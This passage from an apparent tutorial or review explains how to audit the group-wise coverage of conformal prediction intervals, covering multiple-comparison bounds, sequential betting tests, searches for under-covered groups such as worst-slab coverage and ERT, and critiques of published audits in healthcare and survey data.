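5. Give each group the lower bound d(g) − t · s(g)/p(g)². Adding 90% turns this into a bound on coverage.

All the bounds hold simultaneously because t comes from the largest error. If that error is below t, no group's bound is too high. For groups above the cutoff, the amount subtracted simplifies to t · SD(Z)/√p(g), which is inversely proportional to the square root of group size, like an ordinary standard error.

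Without the cutoff p\*, dividing by a very small scale would again let a few tiny groups dominate the maximum. Groups below the cutoff stay in the audit but get much looser bounds. With p\* = 0.01, the value in the paper's experiments, a group making up 0.5% of the data has 2.8 times as much subtracted as its size alone would require, and a group making up 0.1% has 32 times as much. s(g) can also use each group's own standard deviation, but Cherian and Candès advise against this unless it is essential, because estimating so many standard deviations can make the bounds less reliable in small samples.

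For the hospital, the 95% lower bounds are approximately:

| Group | Measured coverage | Unscaled | Rescaled | Bonferroni with Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| B | 89.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| C | 87.1% | 60% | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| D | 86.0% | below zero | 80.3% | 78.5% |

Rescaling loosens the bound for group A by 0.4 points but makes the bounds for C and D usable. If the hospital required coverage of at least 85%, the auditor could certify A and B but not C or D.

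The last column gives each group a one-sided Wilson bound with an error probability of 5%/4, or 1.25%. For four separate groups, this bound is nearly as good as the bootstrap and much simpler. It is also safer for group D, because the bootstrap, like the normal interval, tends to put the lower bound too high for small groups.

The bootstrap is more useful when groups overlap. If an auditor listed the same group twice, Bonferroni would lower every bound, but the bootstrap's critical value would stay the same because the largest error would not change. The measured coverages of overlapping groups, such as women and women over 60, rise and fall partly together, and the bootstrap accounts for this automatically.

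### What the bounds achieved in tests

Cherian and Candès tested their method on 90% conformal intervals for simulated data with one feature, which ran from 0 to 5. Their groups were all 1,275 ranges of the feature with endpoints at multiples of 0.1, such as 1.3 to 2.7. Most of these ranges overlap with many others. Using 4,000 held-out points, they could state with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2. Because the bounds hold for all 1,275 ranges at once, an auditor can pick out the most worrying range after seeing the results.

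Such bounds can be far below the true coverage. In a smaller test with 400 points, one sub-interval with true coverage of 92.4% got a lower bound of 81.1%. With 1,600 points and 90% confidence, the method confirmed coverage of at least 90% for only 5.5% of the sub-intervals that had at least that much. Coverage near 90% is very hard to certify as at least 90%, so an auditor should set the requirement a few points lower.

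The guarantee is also approximate in small samples. Over 200 repetitions, the 90% bounds all held simultaneously 81.5% of the time with 100 points, 86.5% with 800 and 91% with 1,600. For an audit of a few hundred people, the stated confidence is probably too high.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, report a larger shortfall. In their simulations, bootstrap regions with a nominal confidence of 95% contained the true disparities 89% to 93% of the time. Their own method, which reweights the observed people to fit each candidate set of disparities and measures how much reweighting is needed, achieved 94% to 95%. In theory, the bootstrap results should approach 95% as the sample grows, but they did not improve between 2,000 and 8,000 people, so their implementation of the bootstrap may explain part of the difference. The simulations also measured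 disparities in squared error, not in coverage.

Tang and colleagues use "certify" in a weaker sense. They certify a model as fair if the data do not rule out zero disparity in every group. This treats a non-significant result as a pass, so it should not replace lower bounds.

A vendor that calibrates groups separately can also calculate simultaneous ranges for the groups' true coverage before any audit. The method of You and colleagues takes each range from the beta distribution of that group's true coverage, with the error probability divided among the groups. If all four groups' ranges must hold together with 95% probability, the range for group D, which has 30 calibration patients, is about 73% to 99%. These ranges do not replace an audit of the predictor in use.

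### Listing the groups that look under-covered

To flag groups, Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. This rate is the expected share of flagged groups that do not deserve a flag, with the share counted as zero when no group is flagged. The auditor chooses a target rate and sorts the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest. The limit for the k-th p-value is k/m times the target rate. The auditor finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, then flags its group and all groups earlier in the order.

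Holm's method is a stricter alternative. Like Bonferroni, it limits the probability of even one false flag, but it never flags fewer groups. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Suppose an audit tests ten groups for under-coverage. The table shows the six smallest p-values and the limits for an error rate of 10%.

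| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.06 |

Bonferroni flags two groups, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the fourth group, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fifth group's p-value is below its limit.

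At the hospital, one-sided tests against 90% coverage give p-values of 0.021 for C, 0.051 for D, 0.15 for B and 0.95 for A. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the limits in the same order are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10, so the auditor flags only C. Group D just misses its limit, and the auditor could not certify it at 85% either, so its coverage remains unresolved. An auditor should list such groups separately. Roy and colleagues likewise mark groups below a minimum size as too small instead of testing them.

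The list of groups has to be final before the audit. If a vendor split group A into two well-covered halves, there would be five groups, the first limit would drop to 0.02, and C would no longer be flagged. Adding obviously under-covered groups would make doubtful groups easier to flag, because each extra flag loosens the limits. The false discovery rate is an average over audits, so with a rate of 10%, a list of five flags may contain no false ones or several.

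Cherian and Candès calculate the p-values by resampling. For coverage, the auditor measures misses (1 − Z) against a target of 10%, so a positive disparity means under-coverage. The auditor then calculates how many standard errors each group's disparity lies above the tolerance. To estimate a group's standard error, the auditor divides the median absolute change across bootstrap samples by 0.674, which is Φ⁻¹(3/4) for the normal distribution. The formula in the paper uses Φ(3/4), or 0.773, instead, which would make every standard error 13% too small.

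The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can fail when p-values depend on each other in certain ways. Cherian and Candès prove that it does not fail this way in large samples, even if the groups overlap, when the measure takes only the values 0 and 1 and the target is fixed. Coverage measured against the nominal level meets both conditions. If coverage is measured against the population's estimated average instead, the target is not fixed, but they expect the procedure to work there too.

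In the journal version, Cherian and Candès (2024) tested flagging on Californian census data with 89 groups defined by age, race and gender. They looked for groups in which a model misclassified the incomes of more than half the people, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the actual rate was 4.5% with 100 people and 1.4% with 3,200. The rate was low because few groups lie exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also found rates well under its 5% limit in one simulation with separate groups, at 3.1% for its own test and 0.8% for an ordinary t-test. A procedure that flagged nothing would make no false flags, so these rates don't show how well the methods find the groups they should flag.

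Bonferroni bounds and Holm's method are good defaults for a handful of groups named in advance, because they are easy to check by hand and valid however the groups overlap. With dozens of groups, Benjamini–Hochberg finds more of the real coverage problems. The bootstrap is worth the extra effort when there are hundreds of overlapping groups and the auditor needs bounds.

### Looking repeatedly as data arrive

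An auditor may want to check coverage as results come in, for example as a hospital discharges patients each day. These repeated checks are another form of multiple comparison. An auditor who applies an ordinary 5% test at ten equally spaced points as the dataset grows has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is eventually certain.

One correction is to test each new batch at a stricter level, with α/2 for the first, α/4 for the second and so on. The levels add up to α, but with α = 0.05, the p-value has to be below 0.00005 by the tenth batch. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that allows a check after every person. The paper compares a model's outputs between groups, but the method only needs numbers between 0 and 1, so coverage indicators can replace the outputs.

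The simplest adaptation tests one group against the nominal level. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the intervals will miss. After each patient, the auditor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(0.9 − Z),

where the stake λ is between 0 and 10 and the auditor sets it before seeing Z. If true coverage is 90% or more, this factor averages at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore look after every patient and declare under-coverage as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the audit.

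With λ = 0.556, each miss multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each covered patient multiplies it by 0.944. If true coverage is 85%, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 250 patients on average. A one-sided test with a fixed sample needs about the same number for 80% power, but it allows only one look at the data. If coverage were 70%, the betting test would need only about 40 patients on average, so it would detect serious undercoverage early.

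If true coverage were 88%, a gambler who kept the stake λ at 0.556 would lose money in the long run, and the audit would probably never detect the problem. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust the stake after each observation using a rule called online Newton step, which raises it when earlier results have favoured the gambler. They prove that the resulting test eventually detects any constant gap between two groups.

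To compare two groups, the auditor takes one new patient from each and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z₁ − Z₂), where λ can be positive or negative. The wealth stays the same if both patients are covered or both are missed. If 16 patients from A arrive for each one from D, the auditor waits for the D patient and uses the average Z of the A patients. To allow a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor splits the wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts 0.05 from the difference in each. The auditor declares a gap beyond the tolerance when the wealth in either game reaches 40 times its starting amount.

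Several groups can be tested at the same time, each with its own game. With four groups tested against the nominal level, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 20 to 80. If one group's coverage is 85%, this increases the average wait from about 250 of that group's patients to about 370. With 40 groups, it would be about 560. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which monitors groups for unusually many reports of harm, also finds that the correction adds only modestly to the waiting time. This is because wealth grows exponentially when there is a real problem, so quadrupling the threshold adds only a fixed number of patients to the wait.

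Chugg and colleagues used data on credit, income and health insurance to compare betting with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle people between groups. Without a correction, the repeated tests raised far too many false alarms. The halving correction mostly prevented these but slowed detection, and betting usually detected unfair models sooner at the same false alarm rate. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and betting still detected the change without exceeding its false alarm limit. When a model can change like this, an alarm means that coverage was unequal at some point but may not be now, so the auditor should examine recent results separately.

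If a hospital auditor processes patients as they go home, short stays come first and the early results are unrepresentative. Processing patients in order of admission avoids this, but the auditor must wait for long stays to end. Repeated admissions of one patient can also cause false alarms, so using one admission per patient is safer.

The auditor can also certify a group while data arrive, by running a separate game against every possible value of its coverage. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the general method. The values whose games have not yet reached the threshold form a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that stays valid however often the auditor checks it. The hospital could certify 85% coverage for group D as soon as the whole interval lay above 85%. This method assumes that coverage stays constant, so the auditor should start a new sequence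 if the hospital recalibrates or its patients change.

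## Searching for under-covered groups that nobody named in advance

The methods for certifying and flagging start from a list of groups. Every group on the list can have 90% coverage while their intersections do not, as in the earlier example with age and sex. Suppose an auditor checks 90% intervals for 4,000 people and lists four groups: women, men, the ethnic majority and the ethnic minority.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
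|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 1,472 of 1,600 (92%) | 1,408 of 1,600 (88%) | 2,880 of 3,200 (90%) |
| Ethnic minority | 328 of 400 (82%) | 392 of 400 (98%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Everyone | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 3,600 of 4,000 (90%) |

The intervals miss 18% of minority women and only 2% of minority men, although coverage is exactly 90% in all four listed groups.

Adding the four combinations to the list would solve this case, but listing every combination of many attributes leaves too few people in each. The intervals may also under-cover people with nothing demographic in common, such as patients admitted at weekends. Search methods use the audit data to find groups like these.

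### Clusters, bands and set sizes

The simplest method is to cluster people by their features and compute coverage in each cluster. A common choice is the k-means algorithm, which places each person in the cluster whose average features are nearest. K-means doesn't use the coverage indicator Z, so it cannot select people because the intervals happened to miss them. The auditor can therefore treat the clusters like groups named in advance.

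For the same reason, the clusters may be unrelated to coverage. In the simulation by Braun and colleagues described earlier, clustering on eight features hid a large coverage problem that depended on only one of them. Even with 5,000 people, CovGap over the clusters was nearly the same for the bad intervals as for perfect ones.

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, proposed a search that does use Z, called worst-slab coverage. A slab is a band of people whose weighted sum of features lies between two limits. The search has four steps:

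1. Draw a random direction v, which gives each feature a weight, and compute the weighted sum v·x for each person.
2. Sort the people by this sum.
3. Among all bands a ≤ v·x ≤ b that contain at least a share δ of the people, find the one with the lowest coverage.
4. Repeat for many directions (Cauchois and colleagues used 1,000) and report the lowest coverage found.

For the table above, we can code women as 1 and men as 0, and the minority as 1 and the majority as 0. With a weight of 1 on both features, only minority women have a sum of 2, so a band can isolate them. They make up 10% of the people, so the search can find their 82% coverage if δ is 0.1. If δ is 0.2, the lowest coverage it can report is 86.8%, for a band that combines minority women with majority men.

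This method works less well for attributes with many unordered categories, such as nationality, because a band requires numeric values. A vendor could also raise worst-slab coverage by widening every interval. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (2021) therefore reports the absolute difference between worst-slab and marginal coverage.

Size-stratified coverage groups people by the size of their prediction sets. If the skin app's one-label sets contain the true condition 84% of the time and its longer lists 95% of the time, the app is overconfident when it gives a single answer. This check needs no personal data, but it is useless when all intervals have the same length, as happens when the score is the absolute error. The bad intervals in Braun and colleagues' simulation all had the same length, so size-stratified coverage detected nothing.

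Grouping people by their outcomes instead can raise a false alarm. Even a perfect 90% interval misses every sufficiently extreme outcome, so a group of the people with the most extreme outcomes may have zero coverage.

### How a search invents failures

A search for the worst group has the same downward bias as worst-group coverage. Suppose 4,000 people fall into 100 groups of 40, and true coverage is 90% in every group. The lowest measured coverage will average about 77%, but coverage among new people from that group would average 90%.

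A slab search makes far more comparisons. With 1,500 people and δ = 0.1, there are about 900,000 possible bands along each direction, although they overlap heavily. Braun and colleagues measured a worst-slab coverage of 79% for perfect intervals at this sample size and 74% for the bad intervals, so most of the bad intervals' apparent shortfall would have appeared even if they had been perfect. With 50,000 people, the search still reported a failure for the perfect intervals.

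Cauchois and colleagues give a bound on this error. With high probability, measured coverage differs from true coverage, in all bands at once, by at most about a constant times

√(min(d, log M) · log n / (δn)),

where d is the number of features, M the number of directions and n the number of people. More features or directions make the error larger, and a larger minimum band makes it smaller.

In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace the weighted sum with a quadratic function, which can follow curved boundaries. In a simulation with δ = 0.2, this lowered the worst coverage found from 74.8% to 67.4%. They interpret the lower figure as the result of a better search, but they searched and evaluated on the same data. A more flexible search fits more noise (in their version of the bound, d becomes d²), so some of the difference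 may be due to chance.

Sample splitting removes the bias. The auditor searches one part of the audit set, writes down the rule that defines the worst group, and measures that group's coverage in the other part. Suppose the auditor searches half of the 4,000 people and finds that coverage is worst for minority women. The other half contains about 200 minority women, and if the prediction intervals cover 164 of them, the Wilson interval for their coverage runs from 76% to 87%. This interval needs no correction for the search because the second half did not influence the choice of group. If the auditor tests several groups in the second half, the corrections for multiple comparisons apply only to those groups.

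*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) suggests using, for example, 25% of the data for the search and 75% for the evaluation. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, uses half for each and requires a band to contain at least a fifth of the search data. It searches one feature at a time, so it would find nothing wrong in the table of women and men above.

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistics after a search, explains that splitting the data lets the analyst explore the first part in any way without needing a special formula for the interval, but the first part then contributes nothing to the final estimate. Splitting can also fail completely if the second part contains no information about what the search selected. In an audit, this would happen if the search picked a rare group with no members in the second part.

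Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, found that worst-slab coverage was often close to the nominal level after splitting the data. They worried that this could hide real failures, so they mainly used the unsplit version. But the unsplit version shows under-coverage even for perfect intervals, so a low value means little without a comparison.

An auditor can make that comparison by randomly shuffling the Z values among the people, which destroys any link between coverage and features, and then repeating the search. Doing this many times shows how low the result would fall by chance. If the real result is lower than 95% of the shuffled ones, coverage probably varies with the features. The auditor still needs to split the data to estimate how badly the selected group is covered.

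### Predicting whom the intervals will miss

Braun and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. If coverage is 90% for everyone, nobody can predict Z from a person's features better than by always giving a 90% chance of coverage. If a classifier does better on people it was not trained on, coverage must differ from 90% for some of them. The size of the improvement is the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT:

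1. Compute Z for everyone in the audit set and divide the people at random into k parts, usually five.
2. Set one part aside and train a classifier on the others to estimate h(x), the probability that a person with features x is covered.
3. For each person in the part set aside, compute the loss from predicting 1 − α and subtract the loss from predicting h(x).
4. Repeat until every part has been the one set aside, then average the differences over all the people.

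The L2 version uses the squared error as the loss. Write p for the true coverage among people with features x. At a nominal level of 90%, the expected difference for such a person is

(0.9 − p)² − (h − p)².

This equals the squared deviation from nominal coverage when the classifier is exactly right (h = p), and any error in h makes it smaller. The expected L2-ERT can therefore never exceed the true average squared deviation, which *Colorful Pinball* (Chen and Li, 2026) calls the mean squared coverage error. When marginal coverage equals the nominal level, this error is the variance of coverage across people.

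The L1 version considers only whether the classifier predicts coverage above or below 90%. It scores each person as follows:

| Prediction | Person covered | Person missed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Below 90% | −0.1 | +0.9 |

If true coverage is 82% and the classifier predicts less than 90%, the expected score is 0.82 × (−0.1) + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.08, which equals the 8-point deviation from 90%. If the classifier predicts more than 90%, the expected score is −0.08. The expected L1-ERT is therefore at most the average absolute deviation, and it equals that average if the classifier's prediction is on the same side of 90% as true coverage for everyone.

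For the 4,000 people in the table, the true average deviation is 3.2 points. A classifier that distinguishes all four combinations of sex and ethnicity would recover all of it. One that singles out minority women but predicts coverage above 90% for majority men would recover 1.6 points. A logistic regression that only adds separate effects of sex and ethnicity would recover none of it, because coverage is the same for both sexes and for both ethnic groups.

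The limit applies to the expected value, so an estimate from one audit can still be too high by chance. The standard error of L1-ERT is roughly 0.3/√n, or 0.5 percentage points for 4,000 people. Shuffling Z and repeating the procedure gives a more reliable test than this standard error, because the classifiers share most of their training data.

A positive ERT doesn't always mean that coverage varies. If the intervals covered 87% of every kind of person, a classifier that always predicted 87% would produce an L1-ERT of 3 points. Braun and colleagues tested the reverse case, using intervals with 90% coverage for everyone and a target of 80%. When they split ERT into over-coverage and under-coverage, they found about 10 points of over-coverage and no under-coverage. To test only for variation, the auditor can compare the classifier with the overall coverage in its training data instead of the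 nominal level.

### How well the methods detect uneven coverage

On the 1,500 people in Braun and colleagues' simulation, the metrics gave these values for the constant-length intervals, whose coverage was uneven, and for the perfect ones:

| Metric | Uneven intervals | Perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation | 9.8 points | 0 |
| L1-ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| L2-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |
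| CovGap over clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

The L2 figure looks small because it is a squared proportion; its square root is about 9 percentage points. Only the two versions of ERT clearly separated the good intervals from the bad ones. L1-ERT settled near its true value very quickly as the sample grew. L2-ERT needed more data because the classifier has to estimate the coverage probability itself, not just whether it is above or below 90%.

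ERT's advantage depends on the classifier. Braun and colleagues compared several on eight real datasets. The true deviation is unknown for these datasets, so they expressed each result as a percentage of the highest L1-ERT any classifier found. The best classifier averaged 73%. LightGBM, a fast method that combines many decision trees, averaged 69%, and using cluster averages as predictions gave only 34%. They recommend LightGBM and the L1 version as defaults. A low ERT is weak evidence of equal coverage, since a better classifier or more data might reveal a problem.

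ERT can also show whether a different score would help. For house prices in Miami, intervals of constant length had an L1-ERT of 8.4 points. Dividing the errors by an estimate of each case's uncertainty reduced it to 3.3 points.

### Estimating coverage person by person

Zhou and colleagues' framework also trains a classifier to predict Z, but it uses the predictions differently. After adjusting them to match observed frequencies, it averages their distance from the nominal level to give the Conditional Validity Index, or CVI:

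CVI = (1/n) · Σ |h(x) − (1 − α)|.

The framework splits the index into under-coverage and over-coverage. It also reports the share of people whose predicted coverage is too low and their average shortfall. Plotting everyone's predicted coverage from lowest to highest shows whether a small group has very poor coverage or a large group falls slightly short.

These details make the framework useful for diagnosing where intervals under-cover. In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, constant-length intervals had overall coverage close to 90%, but its predictions showed under-coverage during the commuting peaks. Two methods that adapt the interval length to each case reduced this under-coverage.

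The CVI is less suitable for proving that a gap exists, because it measures how far the classifier's predictions of coverage are from 90% without checking whether they are right. If true coverage were 90% for everyone but noise scattered the predictions between 87% and 93%, the CVI would be positive, while L1-ERT would average zero. The CVI formula also averages over the same people whose results trained the classifier. Zhou and colleagues prove that the CVI approaches the true average deviation as the data grow, but it can be too high when the audit set is small.

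The recommended minimum for evaluation is 400 people. This figure comes from simulations of how well the index ranks competing methods, so it may not be enough to establish a coverage gap for a particular group. In one simulation with complex patterns, rankings based on logistic regression were inaccurate because the model was too simple to find where coverage failed.

### Aiming the search at demographic groups

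A search over all the features may find that the intervals fail after a rare operation, which matters to the hospital but doesn't address fairness. To focus on demographic groups, the auditor can give the classifier only attributes such as age, sex and ethnicity. L1-ERT then estimates the average deviation across their combinations without a separate estimate for each one. The audit set must include these attributes, even if the predictor didn't use them.

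Another approach is to train one classifier on the clinical features alone and a second on those features plus the demographic attributes. If the second predicts Z better on held-out patients, coverage differs between demographic groups even among patients with the same recorded clinical features.

The L2 version is the right one for this comparison. Suppose that, among patients with a certain diagnosis, coverage is 86% in one ethnic group and 80% in another of the same size. Both figures are below 90%, so knowing a patient's ethnicity doesn't change which side of 90% the classifier should choose, and L1-ERT stays at 7 points. Accounting for ethnicity raises the average squared deviation from 49 to 58 squared points, so L2-ERT can detect the difference.

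Groups may have unequal coverage even if adding demographic attributes doesn't improve the classifier. Older patients, for example, might be under-covered because they more often have complicated diagnoses, and adding age to a classifier that already uses diagnosis would then improve it little. A feature such as postcode can also stand in for ethnicity in the first classifier. The auditor should therefore also run the search on demographic attributes alone.

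Once a search finds an under-covered group, the auditor needs a rule that describes the people in it, such as "women over 80 admitted as emergencies". The auditor can get one by fitting a small decision tree to the classifier's predictions, and can then test the rule on people whose data was not used for either model. Several different rules may describe the same people, so the auditor should not draw strong conclusions from the exact wording.

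Neither the rule nor the classifier shows why the intervals fail. If age predicts misses, the cause could be any of those described earlier, such as outcomes that are harder to forecast or errors in the records, and these need different remedies. Comparing the groups' forecast errors, the direction of their misses and the quality of their records can help distinguish the causes.

### Predictors that choose groups for themselves

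Some methods run a similar search while they build the prediction sets. Zhou and Sesia's method finds the attribute whose worst group has the highest miss rate in the calibration data. If a test suggests that this group is under-covered, the method recalibrates within that attribute's groups and adds the resulting labels to the ordinary prediction set. It repeats the selection with each possible label for the new person, whose true label is unknown, to avoid the bias of choosing and calibrating on the same data. The final set contains the true label with at least 90% probability among people who share the new person's value of the selected attribute.

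Xu and colleagues train a neural network to find the group, which can then depend on combinations of features. They tested the method on simulated patients with two attributes. Patients with two of the four combinations of those attributes were harder to diagnose, and the method's prediction sets covered at least 90% of them at every sample size. Zhou and Sesia's method, extended to select two attributes, also reached 90% with 500 people, but its sets were considerably larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that groups learned by a network can be harder to interpret than groups defined by named attributes. An auditor still has to check such predictors on new data, because a group that the method did not select may be under-covered.

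## What published audits have found

Four published audits measured coverage in groups that the researchers named in advance. They concern medical care in the United States, the progression of Alzheimer's disease, American opinions about AI and the complications of diabetes. All four report coverage below the nominal level for some groups, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these shortfalls than for others.

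### How the choice of score affected a racial gap

The paper in which Romano and colleagues proposed equalized coverage includes an audit using data on 15,656 people (9,640 non-white and 6,016 white) from a 2016 American survey of medical spending. Their models used 139 features, including age, race, health and insurance, to predict the logarithm of a score for each person's use of care, such as visits to doctors and hospitals. The researchers took the logarithm because a few people use far more care than everyone else. In each of 40 random splits, they used 40% of the people for training, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing.

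| Calibration | Score based on | Non-white coverage | White coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Forecast error | 92.0% | 87.1% | 4.9 points |
| Pooled | Estimated quantiles | 90.5% | 89.4% | 1.1 points |
| Group-wise | Forecast error | 90.4% | 90.2% | 0.2 points |
| Group-wise | Estimated quantiles | 90.2% | 90.1% | 0.1 points |

The 4.9-point gap arose because forecasts were less accurate for white people. In one split, the middle 90% of errors spanned 3.08 units on the logarithmic scale for white people and 2.63 for non-white people. The pooled intervals averaged 2.91 units for both groups, which was too short for white people and longer than necessary for non-white people.

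The quantile-based method first estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of care use for people with given features. The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of this range, counted as negative if the outcome lies inside. These ranges are already wider for people whose use of care is hard to predict, so the same correction worked fairly well for both groups. Changing the score removed most of the gap without separate thresholds. But race was one of the features, so an organisation that is not allowed to use race might see less improvement.

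Romano and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between splits. With groups of this size, the standard error of each gap is roughly 0.5 points, so the 4.9-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The remaining 1.1-point gap may also be real. The nearly equal coverages under group-wise calibration are less informative, because random splitting guarantees them on average.

The deviations from 90% also depend on each group's share of the sample. Non-white people made up 62% of the sample, which kept the pooled threshold close to the one that would give them 90% coverage. If they had made up 40% and the coverage gap had stayed the same, coverage would have been about 92.9% for non-white people and 88.0% for white people. The audit also treats all non-white people as one group, so it cannot reveal under-coverage among, say, Black or Asian people.

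### High-risk groups in Alzheimer's disease

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* audited forecasts of brain and cognitive measurements 12, 24 and 48 months after a patient's first visit. It used two research cohorts, ADNI (400 people, 26 measurements) and OASIS-3 (658 people, 7 measurements). A visit counted as covered only if every available measurement fell within its interval. The study divided each cohort into ten folds, which in ADNI left about 290 people for training, 73 for calibration and 37 for testing in each round.

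The researchers chose one high-risk group for each of nine attributes in ADNI and eight in OASIS-3. They tested each group with two forecasting models at two nominal levels, 90% and 95%, for a total of 68 combinations. According to the abstract, pooled intervals under-covered the high-risk group in 57 of these, but the study's other figures contradict this. In the main text, the failure rate is 44% for pooled calibration and 71% for group-wise calibration.

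The detailed results for one forecasting model cover 34 of the combinations. Group-wise calibration fails in 24 of these (71%). A 44% failure rate for pooled calibration would mean 15 failures, so even if it had also failed in all 34 combinations with the other model, its total would be 49, which is less than 57. At least one of the two methods fails in at least 28 of the 34 combinations in the detailed results, so the figure of 57 probably counts every combination in which either method failed.

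The 68 combinations are also far from independent, because they reuse the same patients for both models and both nominal levels, and because many patients with an Alzheimer's diagnosis also have low scores on cognitive tests.

The average shortfall in pooled coverage was 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9) in groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity, and 0.0 points in demographic groups. The table shows pooled coverage for the demographic groups at a nominal 90%, for one of the two models.

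| High-risk group | ADNI visits | ADNI coverage | OASIS-3 visits | OASIS-3 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 695 | 87.6% |
| Aged 80 and over | 103 | 85.4% | 145 | 84.8% |
| At most 12 years of education | 56 | 91.1% | 226 | 85.8% |
| Non-white | 81 | 95.1% | 236 | 90.7% |

In ADNI, coverage was 5.1 points above nominal for non-white patients and 4.6 points below for the oldest patients, so the two cancelled out in the average across high-risk groups. The study attributes this to the well-covered majority for each attribute, such as patients under 80, but that cannot be right, because the average includes only those high-risk groups. The shortfall for older patients was about 5 points in both cohorts.

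The 6.1-point average shortfall for clinical groups must reflect larger shortfalls in OASIS-3 or with the other model. With the model in the table, the average shortfall in ADNI's clinical groups was only 2.8 points at the 90% level and 1.3 points at the 95% level. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the attributes were separate evidence, although they describe many of the same patients.

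The researchers chose groups at high risk from the disease, but such groups are not always the hardest to forecast, as the high coverage of non-white patients shows. The main results omit the other groups for each attribute, so readers cannot use them to calculate the gap between older and younger patients or tell whether a group not considered high-risk had worse coverage.

Many of the groups are small. In ADNI, the worst pooled coverage at the 90% level was 82.5% (33 of 40 visits), for patients with more severe dementia. The Wilson interval runs from 68% to 91%, and it would be wider if it accounted for repeated visits by the same patients.

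The evidence against group-wise calibration is stronger. At a nominal 95%, it covered only 26 of 45 visits (58%) by ADNI patients with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. The upper limit of a confidence interval that allows for repeated visits is only 78%. The study calibrated each group separately at each forecast horizon, which left about three calibration visits per horizon for these patients. With the largest of three scores as the threshold, expected coverage is only 75%.

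To test this explanation, the researchers combined calibration scores from the other nine folds. For the patients with more severe dementia, group-wise coverage at the 95% level rose from 72.5% to 95.0%. The extra data did not help when everyone shared one threshold, and coverage for APOE4 carriers at the 90% level fell from 88.9% to 86.2%. A lack of calibration data therefore did not cause the carriers' shortfall.

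### Small groups in an American survey

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* used answers that 4,591 members of a Pew Research Center panel gave in August 2024. The models predicted what impact each person expected AI to have, on a five-point scale from "very positive" to "very negative". The strongest model combined many decision trees and used 66 survey answers. Crossing four racial categories with three education levels gave 12 groups of 105 to 1,184 people. Each of 100 random splits put 1,834 people in the training set, 1,383 in the calibration set and 1,374 in the test set.

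Under pooled calibration at a nominal 90%, coverage averaged over the splits ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education. That is a spread of 5.6 points, but the gap within a single split averaged 13.5 points.

The second figure is larger because small groups' coverage varies a lot between splits. A typical test set contained about 45 Black college graduates, so one person changed the group's measured coverage by more than 2 percentage points. The study also repeated the audit with broader groups. The last column below gives the average gap expected in simple random test samples of the same sizes if every group's true coverage were 90%, ignoring survey weights.

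| Groups defined by | Number of groups | Measured gap within splits | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 2.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Race | 4 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Race and education | 12 | 13.5 points | 12 points |

The last column is only a rough guide, because survey weights add noise and the study removed some by keeping the mix of answers in each group about the same in every split. Even so, most of the 13.5 points probably comes from the upward bias in summary gaps. The study attributes the smaller gaps for broader groups to averaging over dissimilar people, but this bias could also explain them.

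Averaging over splits reduces the noise, but the splits all draw on the same people. The data include only 151 Black college graduates, so the standard error of their average coverage is roughly 2 to 3 points. Their coverage is 3.3 points below nominal, which is unsurprising for the lowest of 12 groups. The audit gives a reason to collect more data on them, but does not establish that they are under-covered.

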